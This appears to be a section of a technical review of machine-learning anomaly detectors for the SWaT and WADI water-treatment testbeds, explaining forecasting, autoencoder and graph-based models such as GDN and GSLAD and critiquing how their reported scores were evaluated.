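An autoencoder sees the reading that it has to judge and may learn to copy it. A forecasting model sees only earlier readings. Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, built one of the first for the whole of SWaT. An LSTM reads the log up to the previous second and then gives a probability for every possible position of each actuator and a bell curve for each sensor value. The variables come in a fixed order, and each prediction also uses the true values of those before it. With $q_j$ as the probability of the position that actuator $j$ actually took, and $r_k$ as the probability density at the value that sensor $k$ actually showed, the anomaly score is

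$$-\sum_{j=1}^{26}\log q_j \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{25}\log r_k$$

If the model gives a valve a 99% chance of staying closed and it stays closed, the valve adds 0.01 to the score. If the valve opens instead, it adds 4.6. This scoring suits actuators better than squared error because the model never has to predict an intermediate position such as 45% open.

The detector had a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.80, but it flagged no time steps in 23 of the 36 attacks. It flagged 94% of attack 28, in which a stage 3 pump stayed off. That attack lasted 35,899 seconds (about ten hours), or 66% of all attack time, so it accounts for about 0.62 of the 0.68 recall.

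Inoue and colleagues found that the model usually detected a sensor stuck at an abnormal value but missed abnormal actuator movements and gradual changes. It missed all three attacks in which a tank's level reading changed by a millimetre or less per second, presumably because each new value was so close to the last that the forecast error stayed small. They also confirmed that attacks 5, 9, 12, 15 and 18, which are excluded from the usual count of 36, had no effect on the plant's physical state.

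Their tuning shows how hard it is to choose a detector from normal data alone. Errors on a held-out normal day were lowest after about 13 passes through the training data, but the model did much better on the attacks after 58 passes, so they used that version and picked the threshold that gave the best F1 on the attack data. An operator without recorded attacks could not have made either choice this way. Training also took about two weeks, whereas a one-class support vector machine, a simpler method that draws a boundary around normal windows, trained in 30 minutes and had almost the same F1.

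A year later, in *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai replaced the LSTM with a one-dimensional convolutional network. The network slides small filters along the time axis of each variable to pick out short patterns, such as a rise or a sudden step, and combines them to predict the next second. One pass through the data took 64 seconds with four convolutional layers and 2,350 seconds with three LSTM layers.

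Kravchik and Shabtai's detector divides each variable's error by its usual spread and takes the largest value. It raises an alarm only if that value stays above the threshold for a set time, and they tried times between 50 and 300 seconds. This delay is meant to avoid false alarms from the brief jump in error when a pump switches on or off in normal operation. They chose the delay and the threshold by their F1 on the attacks, as Inoue and colleagues had done with theirs.

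With a separate model for each stage, the detectors together found 32 of the 36 attacks. The four they missed, numbers 4, 13, 14 and 29, did not have their expected effect on the plant. Kravchik and Shabtai report an F1 of 0.92 when counting attacks, with no false alarms, and about 0.86 when counting time steps. The 0.92 is based on a recall of 0.853, which fits 29 of 34 attacks rather than 32 of 36, so the two results probably use different attack counts.

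The improvement over 13 attacks is large, but part of it comes from the scoring. Kravchik and Shabtai count an attack as found if an alarm overlaps the attack or a fixed period after it, while Inoue and colleagues credit only alarms during the labelled time steps.

A single model for the whole plant did worse than separate models for each stage, with an F1 of 0.78 when scored by attack. Kravchik and Shabtai suspect their networks were too small to learn the delayed dependencies between stages. Separate models avoid that problem but cannot use those dependencies.

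### The 2021 comparison

When Deng and Hooi introduced GDN, they compared it with earlier detectors in a table that later papers have often reused. Three of the rows concern models from this group:

| Model | SWaT precision | SWaT recall | SWaT F1 | WADI precision | WADI recall | WADI F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| LSTM-VAE | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
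| MAD-GAN | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

On SWaT, the LSTM-VAE and MAD-GAN score clearly higher than the older autoencoder, but all three score below 0.79, the F1 a detector would get by finding only the ten-hour attack and raising no false alarms. On WADI, which has no such attack, the LSTM-VAE scores lower than the autoencoder and MAD-GAN only slightly higher.

The rows also come from different experiments. The autoencoder and MAD-GAN figures match those in *MAD-GAN*, which reports the MAD-GAN results with the best F1, while Deng and Hooi set their own threshold from normal validation data. The amount of normal data used for the WADI figures is also unclear, since *MAD-GAN* gives 1,048,571 training readings in a table and 789,371 in the text.

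Results for a single type of model can vary more than the results in this table do. Fährmann and colleagues list autoencoder results from *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* with an F1 of up to 0.89 on SWaT and 0.75 on WADI, far above the 0.61 and 0.34 in the table. They object that the window lengths and thresholds there differed between the two recordings, which suggests tuning to the test data. The 2021 figures are therefore useful for showing what researchers compared their results with, but they are weak evidence of how well an autoencoder can perform.

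### Two models from 2026

*PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the frequencies in a window instead of the readings. A Fourier transform splits each sensor's signal into waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). Most detectors discard the phase, although it contains information about timing, such as the delay between a pump starting and the flow responding. PhaseNet++ keeps both magnitude and phase, and measures how consistent the phase difference is between each pair of sensors. It uses this consistency to weight the information it passes between sensors, so it is partly a graph model.

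The detector reaches an F1 of 0.91 and a ROC-AUC of 0.96 on SWaT, without point adjustment and with a threshold set on normal validation data. The test set has 546 attack windows and 2,080 normal windows held out from training. Attacks make up 21% of it, compared with 12% of the original attack file, and this higher share by itself makes a high F1 easier to obtain.

The source of the normal windows is a more serious problem. Bommireddy and colleagues divide 1,387,098 normal readings between training, validation and testing, but the seven normal days contain only 496,800. The total equals the sum of both versions of the normal recording, which differ in length by half an hour, and the 395,298 normal readings in the attack file. If they pooled these three, most normal readings occur twice, and some test windows may be copies of training windows. They also acknowledge not training a version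 without the phase information, so the score is not evidence that phase helps.

*Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, which Apartsin and Aperstein published in July 2026, keeps the autoencoder but largely stops using its reconstruction error. Their detector, LatAD, learns the latent representation and a set of clusters within it at the same time. Each cluster stands for a way in which the plant normally runs, such as filling or backwashing. The latent points follow a mixture of $K$ bell curves,

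$$p(z)=\sum_{c=1}^{K}\pi_c\,N\left(z\,|\,\mu_c,\sigma_c^2\right)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of normal operation in cluster $c$. A window scores high if its latent point lies where normal windows are rare. To keep a disturbance in a few variables from disappearing among more than a hundred others, LatAD also does this separately for groups of closely correlated variables, 45 of them on WADI and 26 on SWaT.

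Apartsin and Aperstein divided the attack windows by difficulty. A window is easy if some variable's average leaves its normal range by enough to exceed a threshold from the training data, and difficult otherwise. These are the ROC-AUC values, averaged over five training runs for the learned models:

| Model | WADI, all | WADI, difficult | SWaT, all | SWaT, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range rule | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
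| Autoencoder | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| USAD | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| TranAD | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| LatAD | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The SWaT test is lenient. Its normal windows come from the end of the seven normal days, so it leaves out the slow recoveries after attacks and most of the drift that a detector would encounter later. Even the range rule is almost perfect on this test. All 38 difficult windows also come from one attack.

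The WADI result is more informative but rests on only 19 difficult windows. The best older method there is isolation forest, which scores points by how easily random splits separate them from the rest. It reaches 0.68. The 95% confidence interval for LatAD's lead over it runs from −0.005 to 0.257, so the lead may be due to chance. LatAD leads USAD and TranAD by much more. Apartsin and Aperstein developed the grouping on the same recordings they used for their reported results, and they call for tests on other plants.

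### Where the estimates go wrong

On WADI's difficult windows, the autoencoder, USAD and TranAD all have a ROC-AUC below 0.5, which means their errors tend to be smaller on these attacks than on normal operation. A model flexible enough to rebuild many kinds of normal operation can also rebuild combinations of readings that never occur. In the three-variable example, a third latent number would let the model copy any input, so the flow through the closed valve would produce no error.

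Apartsin and Aperstein tested this by averaging pairs of normal WADI windows from different clusters to make 1,000 combinations that the plant would hardly ever produce. Reconstruction error was usually lower for these than for real normal windows, giving a ROC-AUC of 0.08, compared with 0.72 for latent density. The test somewhat exaggerates the weakness, because averaging also smooths out extremes and makes a window easier to reconstruct, and it covers only one trained model. On SWaT's difficult windows, reconstruction error was the best single part of their score, at 0.97, so the weakness depends on the kind of attack.

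Actuators also distort the errors. A pump is either on or off, so a model that predicts a switch a few seconds early or late makes the largest possible error for those seconds, even though nothing is wrong. Kravchik and Shabtai's waiting time suppresses these jumps, but also real disturbances shorter than the wait.

Variables that hardly change cause the opposite problem. Detectors commonly divide each variable by its standard deviation in the training data. If the standard deviation is 0.001, a change of 0.05 counts as 50 standard deviations and adds 2,500 to the sum of squared errors, whereas the other 122 WADI variables would together add 122 if each were off by one standard deviation. The change may come from an attack or a recalibrated sensor. To limit this effect without dropping such variables, Apartsin and Aperstein cap each WADI value at ten standard deviations.

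A false reading can also distort a model's estimates of other variables. In one WADI attack, a stage 1 flow sensor gave false readings within its normal range. Deng and Hooi found the largest error at the valve that controls this flow. Their model had learned that the two change together, so when the false flow rose, it predicted that the valve would open. The valve did not move. The alarm was correct, but an operator who checked the variable with the largest error would have inspected a valve that was working properly. Deng and Hooi's model uses a graph, but the same can happen in any model that estimates one variable from others.

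## Detectors that learn a graph of sensors and actuators

When an inlet valve has been closed for several minutes, the flow meter behind it has read zero throughout. A model that forecasts the flow only from its own history will predict zero again, so it will make a large error if the valve then opens, even though nothing is wrong. A model that also uses the valve's state can predict the rise, and it can detect a fault when the meter shows water flowing through a closed valve.

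Detectors without a graph can also learn how sensors and actuators depend on each other, but they have to find these dependencies among all the variables at once. SWaT's 51 variables form 2,550 ordered pairs and WADI's 127 columns form 16,002, and many of the paired variables are barely related. A graph model treats each variable as a node and predicts its readings using the nodes linked to it. The recordings don't include these links, so most graph models learn them from the normal data.

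### How GDN chooses neighbours

GDN, which Deng and Hooi introduced in 2021, first gives each variable $i$ an embedding, a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ that describes how the variable behaves. The vector has 64 numbers on SWaT and 128 on WADI. They start out random, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network. The vectors can express several kinds of similarity between variables at once. For example, the level sensors of two tanks may behave alike, and so may the level sensor and the water quality sensor of a single tank.

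GDN then compares every pair of embeddings by their cosine similarity,

$$e_{ji} = \frac{\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{v}_j}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_j\|}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For each variable $i$, it keeps links only from the $k$ variables with the highest similarity:

$$A_{ji} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } e_{ji} \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values for } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

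As an example, take four variables with embeddings of only two numbers. The inlet flow has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and $k$ is 2:

| Candidate | Embedding | Similarity to the inlet flow | Neighbour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | Yes |
| Tank level | (1, 0) | 0.80 | Yes |
| pH | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | No |

GDN would therefore use the valve and the level to help predict the flow. It selects neighbours separately for each variable, so the links have a direction. The pH sensor has a similarity of 0.28 to the valve, 0 to the flow and −0.6 to the level, so its two neighbours are the valve and the flow. The flow then helps to predict the pH, but not the reverse.

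The pH sensor also shows a weakness of the rule. Every variable gets exactly $k$ neighbours, even if it resembles none of the others, and a variable with more than $k$ useful neighbours loses some of them. Deng and Hooi set $k$ to 15 for SWaT and 30 for WADI, so GDN keeps 765 of SWaT's 2,550 possible links (30%) and 3,810 of WADI's 16,002 (24%).

### From neighbours to a prediction

To predict the next reading, GDN uses the last five readings of each variable, which cover only 50 seconds. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the five readings of variable $i$. A weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$, which all variables share, turns them into a longer vector, and GDN joins this to the embedding:

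$$\mathbf{g}_i = \mathbf{v}_i \oplus \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}_i$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means placing one vector after the other. An attention function then scores how much neighbour $j$ matters to variable $i$ at this moment, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$\pi(i,j) = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(\mathbf{a}^{\top}(\mathbf{g}_i \oplus \mathbf{g}_j)\right), \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(\pi(i,j)\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\left(\pi(i,m)\right)}$$

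Here $\mathbf{a}$ is a learned vector, LeakyReLU is a function that shrinks negative values, and the sum runs over the neighbours of $i$ and $i$ itself. The weights then combine the readings:

$$\mathbf{z}_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\alpha_{i,i}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{i,j}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}_j\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours. If the scores for predicting the inlet flow were 2 for the valve, 1 for the flow's own history and 0 for the tank level, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the prediction would depend mostly on the valve.

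The scores depend on the current readings, so the weights change from one step to the next. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2024), who extend GDN in *Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection based on Enhancing Graph Attention Networks*, point out that the graph's links stay the same on the test data because the embeddings are fixed after training.

In the last step, GDN multiplies each $\mathbf{z}_i$ by its embedding, number by number, and passes the results through ordinary network layers $f_\theta$ that predict all the readings at once:

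$$\hat{\mathbf{s}} = f_\theta\left(\left[\mathbf{v}_1 \circ \mathbf{z}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{v}_N \circ \mathbf{z}_N\right]\right)$$

Training minimises the mean squared error of this prediction on normal data, and the largest scaled error at each step is the anomaly score.

### What GDN detected and missed

On SWaT, Deng and Hooi report a precision of 99.35%, a recall of 68.12% and a point-wise F1 of 0.81. On WADI the figures are 97.50%, 40.19% and 0.57. Precision is high partly because they set the threshold at the highest score in the validation data, which few normal readings exceed. The precision and recall figures correspond to about four minutes of false alarms in 110 hours of normal operation on SWaT, and less than two minutes in 45 hours on WADI.

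The tradeoff is that GDN raised no alarm for 4.8 of the roughly 15 hours of attacks on SWaT, and for about an hour and 43 minutes of the nearly three hours on WADI. These figures don't show how many attacks it missed entirely. A detector that flagged 40% of each WADI attack would have the same recall as one that flagged 40% of the attacks in full and missed the rest, but the first would be much more useful to an operator.

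GDN's recall on SWaT is especially hard to interpret because the ten-hour attack makes up about 64% of the attack time. If GDN flagged all of that attack, its recall of 68% means it flagged only about a ninth of the time in all the other attacks. The WADI result is better evidence for the method because no single attack dominates it. GDN's F1 on WADI is 0.57, compared with 0.37 for MAD-GAN, the best of the earlier detectors in Deng and Hooi's table.

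Later reruns did not reach these scores. Jo and Lee (2024), in *Edge Conditional Node Update Graph Neural Network*, trained GDN ten times and got an average F1 of 0.73 on SWaT and 0.42 on WADI, without point adjustment. They chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, which requires the attack labels and should have raised the scores. Deng and Hooi report one score per dataset with no measure of spread, so their results may come from a favourable run.

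They also tested three reduced versions of GDN:

| Version | SWaT precision | SWaT recall | SWaT F1 | WADI precision | WADI recall | WADI F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GDN | 99.35% | 68.12% | 0.81 | 97.50% | 40.19% | 0.57 |
| Every variable linked to every other | 97.41% | 64.70% | 0.78 | 92.21% | 35.12% | 0.51 |
| Attention without embeddings | 92.31% | 61.25% | 0.76 | 91.86% | 33.49% | 0.49 |
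| Equal weights instead of attention | 71.05% | 65.06% | 0.68 | 61.33% | 38.85% | 0.48 |

Removing attention reduced performance the most, and nearly all of the loss was in precision. On SWaT, the total duration of false alarms grew from about four minutes to about four hours. Deng and Hooi attribute this to noise from treating all neighbours equally, which makes sense because the top-$k$ rule gives nearly every variable some poor neighbours.

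Replacing the learned graph with one that links every variable to every other made less difference, lowering F1 by 0.03 on SWaT and 0.06 on WADI. GDN's F1 on SWaT had a standard deviation of 0.045 across Jo and Lee's ten runs, so a gap of 0.03 between two single scores could easily be due to chance.

The importance of attention is also specific to GDN's design, in which a valve passes the same transformed readings to every variable that uses it and only the weight differs. Jo and Lee's model, ECNU-GNN, has no attention. It transforms a neighbour's readings separately for each link, using the embeddings at both ends, so a valve can contribute different information to the flow and level predictions. Adding attention lowered the model's best F1 from 0.85 to 0.83 on SWaT and from 0.64 to 0.51 on WADI. Jo and Lee found that attention made the transformed readings more alike, which undid the benefit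 of transforming them separately.

### Other ways to build the graph

*Multivariate Time-series Anomaly Detection via Graph Attention Network* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced MTAD-GAT, which was developed at Microsoft and Peking University and is slightly older than GDN. The model links every variable to every other instead of selecting links, and relies on attention to find the useful ones. It has two attention layers. In the first, each node is a variable with its readings over a window of 100 steps. In the second, each node is a time step with the readings of all variables, so the model can compare two distant moments directly.

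A recurrent network combines the output of both layers and passes it to two models that train together. One forecasts the next reading and the other, a variational autoencoder, reconstructs the window. The anomaly score adds up both kinds of error over the $N$ variables:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2 + \gamma(1-p_i)}{1+\gamma}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the autoencoder assigns to the reading, and $\gamma$, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.8, balances the two parts. They illustrate why both are useful with a periodic signal whose regular pattern broke while its values stayed in their normal range. The forecasting model detected this, but the reconstruction model did not.

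Zhao and colleagues tested MTAD-GAT on the two NASA recordings and on Microsoft's own server data. Removing attention over variables lowered the average F1 by 3.2%, and removing attention over time lowered it by 2.5%. These scores are point-adjusted and come from systems that lack the physical connections in SWaT and WADI. In Jo and Lee's reruns, MTAD-GAT averaged an F1 of 0.75 on SWaT but only 0.26 on WADI, where GDN averaged 0.42. MTAD-GAT may do worse on WADI because attention fails to pick out the relevant connections in a complete graph of 127 variables, although the two models differ in many other ways.

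Chen, Chen and colleagues object to GDN's top-$k$ rule for two reasons. Comparing every pair of embeddings becomes expensive as the number of variables grows, and two variables with similar embeddings need not have a strong connection. Their model, GTA, learns a probability $\pi_1^{i,j}$ that a link from variable $i$ to variable $j$ exists, and a probability $\pi_0^{i,j}$ that it does not. During training it draws links at random from these probabilities. A plain random draw would block the gradients that training depends on, so GTA uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax:

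$$z_c^{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi_c^{i,j} + g_c)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{v \in \{0,1\}}\exp\left((\log \pi_v^{i,j} + g_v)/\tau\right)}$$

The $g$ terms are random noise. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, $z$ approaches a yes-or-no value, and a link with a probability of 0.8 appears in about 80% of the draws. Training starts with all variables connected, and a penalty lowers the probabilities so that links survive only if they improve the forecast. A variable can therefore end up with two neighbours or twenty. GTA avoids comparing embeddings, but it still stores a probability for every ordered pair of variables.

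GTA feeds the graph into a transformer, which forecasts the next reading from the last 60 steps, or ten minutes. It also passes along the difference between a variable's readings and its neighbour's to represent disturbances that spread with a delay.

Chen, Chen and colleagues report that GTA reached an F1 of 0.91 on SWaT and 0.84 on WADI, compared with 0.81 and 0.57 for GDN. The comparison is unfair to GDN because GTA's scores use point adjustment and the threshold with the best F1, whereas GDN's are point-wise and use a threshold set from normal data. When Jo and Lee scored both models the same way, without point adjustment, GTA averaged 0.78 on SWaT and 0.41 on WADI. It still scored higher than GDN on SWaT, but not on WADI.

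*Learning Sparse Latent Graph Representations for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Han and Woo, 2022) introduces FuSAGNet (Fused Sparse Autoencoder and Graph Net), which is built partly on GDN's code. FuSAGNet first compresses the readings with a sparse autoencoder, which keeps most of its latent values at or near zero. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to noise. A decoder then reconstructs the input from the latent values, and a graph attention network like GDN's forecasts the next readings from them. The anomaly score uses both the reconstruction and forecasting errors. FuSAGNet also uses each variable's plant stage when it learns the embeddings.

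Lee and colleagues reran FuSAGNet ten times and found an average F1 of 0.78 on SWaT and 0.53 on WADI. The WADI score is clearly better than GDN's in reruns, but FuSAGNet's design changes several things at once, so the scores do not show whether the improvement comes from the sparse autoencoder, the second error or the stage information.

### Graphs that change over time

The dependencies between a plant's sensors and actuators change with what the plant is doing. For example, SWaT's stage 6 pump affects the pressure in stage 3 only during a membrane wash, but GDN uses the same set of links in all situations. Pei, Song and colleagues argue in *Contrast to Detect* (2026) that static graphs cause false alarms when the relationships between variables drift.

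Chen, Feng and Wirjanto's model, DyGraphAD, forecasts the graph itself. It detected the overflow of SWaT's first tank from the mismatch between flow and level. The model divides the last 30 time steps into six segments of five and builds a graph for each. For every pair of variables, it computes the dynamic time warping distance, which is measured after stretching and shifting one series to match the other, so that a short delay between a valve and its flow does not count as a difference. It then converts the distance $D$ into a similarity between 0 and 1, $\exp(-D^2/\tau)$. One part of the model predicts the sixth graph from the first five, and another forecasts the readings.

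The combined score for a variable is $1/(1/a + 1/b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the errors of the two forecasts. The score is always lower than either error, so an attack that disturbs only one forecast could still score low. But in the tests the combination did better than either half, with a point-adjusted F1 of 0.92 on SWaT and 0.85 on WADI. The history of the graph mattered most on WADI, where the F1 of the graph half fell from 0.84 to 0.69 when Chen, Feng and Wirjanto used the latest graph as the prediction for the next one.

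*GSLAD* (Zhang, Khuri and colleagues, September 2026) also treats a changed graph as evidence of an anomaly. Zhang and colleagues observe that in GDN and most of its successors, the graph only routes information, and the anomaly score comes entirely from the model's errors on the readings. Those errors can stay small when only the relationships between readings change, as happened in the tank overflow.

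GSLAD computes a new strength $s_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, for every link in every window, and the calculation includes an average over all variables that reflects the plant's current operating condition. After a first round of training, it sorts the graphs from normal operation into $K$ clusters, one for each typical condition, and records the mean $\mu_{k,ij}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,ij}$ of every link in each cluster. The structural part of the anomaly score is the distance to the nearest cluster:

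$$d = \min_{k}\,\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{(s_{ij}-\mu_{k,ij})^2}{\sigma_{k,ij}^2+\sigma_0^2}$$

The constant $\sigma_0$ prevents division by values close to zero. Ignoring $\sigma_0$, a change of 0.1 adds 25 to the sum for a link that normally varies by 0.02, but only 0.25 for a link that normally varies by 0.2. Because the detector uses the nearest cluster, a switch from filling to backwashing should not raise an alarm if the training data contain both. An operating condition that first appears after training would still look like an attack.

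In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GSLAD had a ROC-AUC of 0.86 on SWaT, compared with 0.74 for GDN and 0.76 for MTAD-GAT. On WADI, GSLAD scored 0.70 and the other two scored 0.61, but several models without a graph did slightly better, including a simple linear forecaster at 0.71. GSLAD had the highest area under the precision-recall curve on WADI, a measure that is more sensitive than ROC-AUC to false alarms when attacks are rare.

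*DARTs* (2025) offers some evidence that learned graphs stay stable in normal operation and change during attacks. Its plots of graphs learned on SWaT look much the same for the training data and for normal stretches of the test data, but different for an attack. The plots cover only a few chosen segments, so they can't establish how often this happens. SWaT also recovers slowly after attacks, so the graphs for some stretches labelled normal would probably look less stable.

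### Adding knowledge of the plant's stages

The models described so far learn their links mostly or entirely from data, although the plant's diagrams already record much of its structure. Bello and colleagues build a fixed graph for SWaT by linking variables that measure similar properties or belong to the same stage. *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the actual layout of water distribution networks, with junctions, tanks and pumps as nodes and pipes as links.

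Lee and colleagues combine both approaches in a model from July 2026. They found that GDN's learned graph lacked some of the links among the four variables that move together during SWaT's membrane wash. Lee and colleagues' model gives every variable two embeddings, $\mathbf{e}_1$ for its role as a source of information and $\mathbf{e}_2$ for its role as a target. The similarity for a link from $j$ to $i$ is

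$$C_{ji} = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\mathbf{e}_1(j)^{\top}\mathbf{e}_2(i)}{\|\mathbf{e}_1(j)\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_2(i)\|}\right)$$

so the similarity itself now has a direction, unlike GDN's. From these values the model builds three graphs:

| Graph | Permitted neighbours of a variable | Number kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | All other variables | $k$ |
| Same stage | Variables in the same stage | A share $\alpha$ of the variables in that stage |
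| Adjacent stages | Variables in directly connected stages | A share $\alpha$ of the variables in those stages |

Lee and colleagues chose $k = 10$ for both testbeds, with $\alpha = 0.6$ for SWaT and $\alpha = 0.3$ for WADI. In SWaT, stage 3 has nine variables, so each of them has about five neighbours in the same-stage graph. Stage 3 adjoins stages 2 and 4, and also stage 6 through the backwash line. Those three stages have 24 variables in total, so each stage 3 variable has about 14 neighbours in the adjacent-stage graph. Knowledge of the stages only limits which links are possible, and the model learns which of those to use.

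A convolutional network first summarises the last 15 readings of each variable, which cover two and a half minutes. Three attention networks, one for each graph, then gather information from each variable's neighbours. To predict a variable, the model joins the three results for that variable with its two embeddings and passes them through a small network. It scores anomalies the same way as GDN.

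These are the averages over ten runs, without point adjustment:

| Model | SWaT precision | SWaT recall | SWaT F1 | WADI precision | WADI recall | WADI F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ECNU-GNN | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Multi-graph model | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

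On SWaT, the multi-graph model scored 0.014 higher than ECNU-GNN, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of either model. On WADI, it scored 0.076 higher, a difference much too large to be explained by variation between runs, though it still missed 43% of the attack time.

Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the model:

| Version | SWaT F1 | WADI F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.823 | 0.649 |
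| Without the unrestricted graph | 0.807 | 0.598 |
| Without the adjacent-stage graph | 0.800 | 0.611 |
| Without the same-stage graph | 0.792 | 0.612 |
| Without both stage graphs | 0.777 | 0.592 |
| Embeddings left out of the final prediction | 0.803 | 0.570 |

Removing both stage graphs lowers F1 by about 0.05 on each recording, so they seem to help, but they account for only part of the improvement over GDN. Without any information about the stages, the model still has an F1 of 0.59 on WADI, compared with 0.42 for GDN. That difference is about three quarters of the total gain and must come from the rest of the design, including the longer window and the two embeddings. On WADI, leaving the embeddings out of the final prediction lowered F1 more than removing both stage graphs did.

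It is also uncertain how much of the remaining gain comes from the knowledge itself. Each stage graph adds an attention network, and the extra capacity might improve the forecasts however the variables are grouped. Lee and colleagues did not test a version with variables assigned to stages at random, which would separate the two explanations.

Two attacks on SWaT show how the stage graphs can help. In the first, the stage 3 valve MV303 failed to open. It normally moves together with MV301, another valve in the same stage, and only the versions with the same-stage graph had clearly larger errors at MV301 during the attack. In the second, the stage 5 water quality sensor AIT504 gave a falsely high reading. The versions with the adjacent-stage graph kept predicting a much lower value, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a steady flow reading in stage 4. The other versions' predictions followed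 the false reading, and they missed the attack. Lee and colleagues chose these two cases because they fit the design, so the ten-run averages are a better guide to how much the graphs help.

Lee and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, as Jo and Lee had done for the GDN and ECNU-GNN scores reused in this comparison. The comparison is therefore reasonably even, but all the scores are higher than an operator without recorded attacks could expect.

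Lee and colleagues tried 80 combinations of $k$, $\alpha$ and embedding size and picked the one with the best F1 on the validation data. The validation data are 10% of the normal recording and contain no attacks, so any detection there is a false alarm and F1 cannot rank the candidates. Lee and colleagues do not explain how they calculated it. If the attack recording played any part in the choice, the reported scores overstate how well the model would perform on a new plant. The seven models whose scores come from Jo and Lee would not have had the same advantage, because their settings were chosen elsewhere.

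### What a learned link means

Training keeps a link in a learned graph if the link reduces the forecasting error on normal data. A variable can help predict another without physically influencing it, so the graph may not match the physical connections in the plant. Zhao and colleagues write that MTAD-GAT's attention over variables captures "causal relationships" between them, but nothing in the training checks whether the relationships are causal.

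GDN can link two signals because they share a cause, even if neither affects the other. Deng and Hooi plotted GDN's embeddings for WADI and found a tight cluster of flow controller signals from tanks that perform similar functions. GDN is likely to link these signals because their embeddings are similar. Two consumer tanks may fill and empty together because both follow the town's simulated demand, but opening one tank's valve does not fill the other.

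Control loops also make the direction of influence harder to determine. In SWaT's first tank, an open valve raises the water level, and a low level makes the controller open the valve. Each variable therefore helps predict the other, and the recording of normal operation contains no experiment in which someone moved the valve while everything else stayed the same.

A missing link is equally weak evidence that two variables are independent. If a pump's state and the flow beside it carry nearly the same information, a model needs only one of them to predict the pressure downstream. GDN's graph omitted real connections in the membrane wash. In GDN's published equations, the final layers receive the results for all variables together, so one variable can affect the prediction of another without a link between them.

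The meaning of a link differs between models. GDN links variables with similar embeddings, and DyGraphAD strongly links variables whose recent readings have a similar shape. Pei and colleagues instead link the pairs of variables whose readings are most dissimilar, because they use their graphs only to guide training.

Some researchers have tried to build causal direction into the graph. *Entropy Causal Graphs for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) introduces CGAD, which bases its links on transfer entropy. Transfer entropy measures how much one variable's past improves predictions of another beyond what the second variable's own past provides. This rules out some accidental similarities, but it still measures predictive value, which a hidden common cause can also produce. It also did not improve detection. In Lee and colleagues' ten reruns, CGAD averaged an F1 of 0.75 on SWaT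 and 0.35 on WADI, where GDN scored 0.42.

A graph drawn from the pipes has a clear physical meaning, but it omits the control system. For example, it doesn't link a level sensor to the pump that its reading switches on, because no pipe runs between them. To find out whether one device acts on another, an engineer would need both the piping diagram and the controller's program, or would need to operate the device and watch what changes.

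## Turning model errors into alarms when normal operation changes

The rule that turns a model's residuals into alarms can affect the results more than the choice of model does. It also has to keep working when the plant's normal operation drifts from the training data.

### From residual to alarm

GDN's rule has four steps. Deng and Hooi first put the residuals $r_{i,t}$ on a common scale:

$$a_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t}-m_i}{q_i}$$

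Here $m_i$ is the median residual of variable $i$, and $q_i$ is the interquartile range, the width of the band that holds the middle half of its residuals. Suppose a flow sensor has a median residual of 0.05 and an interquartile range of 0.05, and the model is off by 0.60. The scaled error is (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 11. For a sensor that is harder to predict, with a median of 0.50 and an interquartile range of 0.20, the same error gives a scaled error of only 0.5.

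The second step takes the largest scaled error over all variables. If one variable scores 11, a level sensor 2 and a pump 0.4, the anomaly score is 11. Averaging over SWaT's 51 variables would reduce the 11 to about 0.2 if the other 50 scored zero, which would hide the disturbance.

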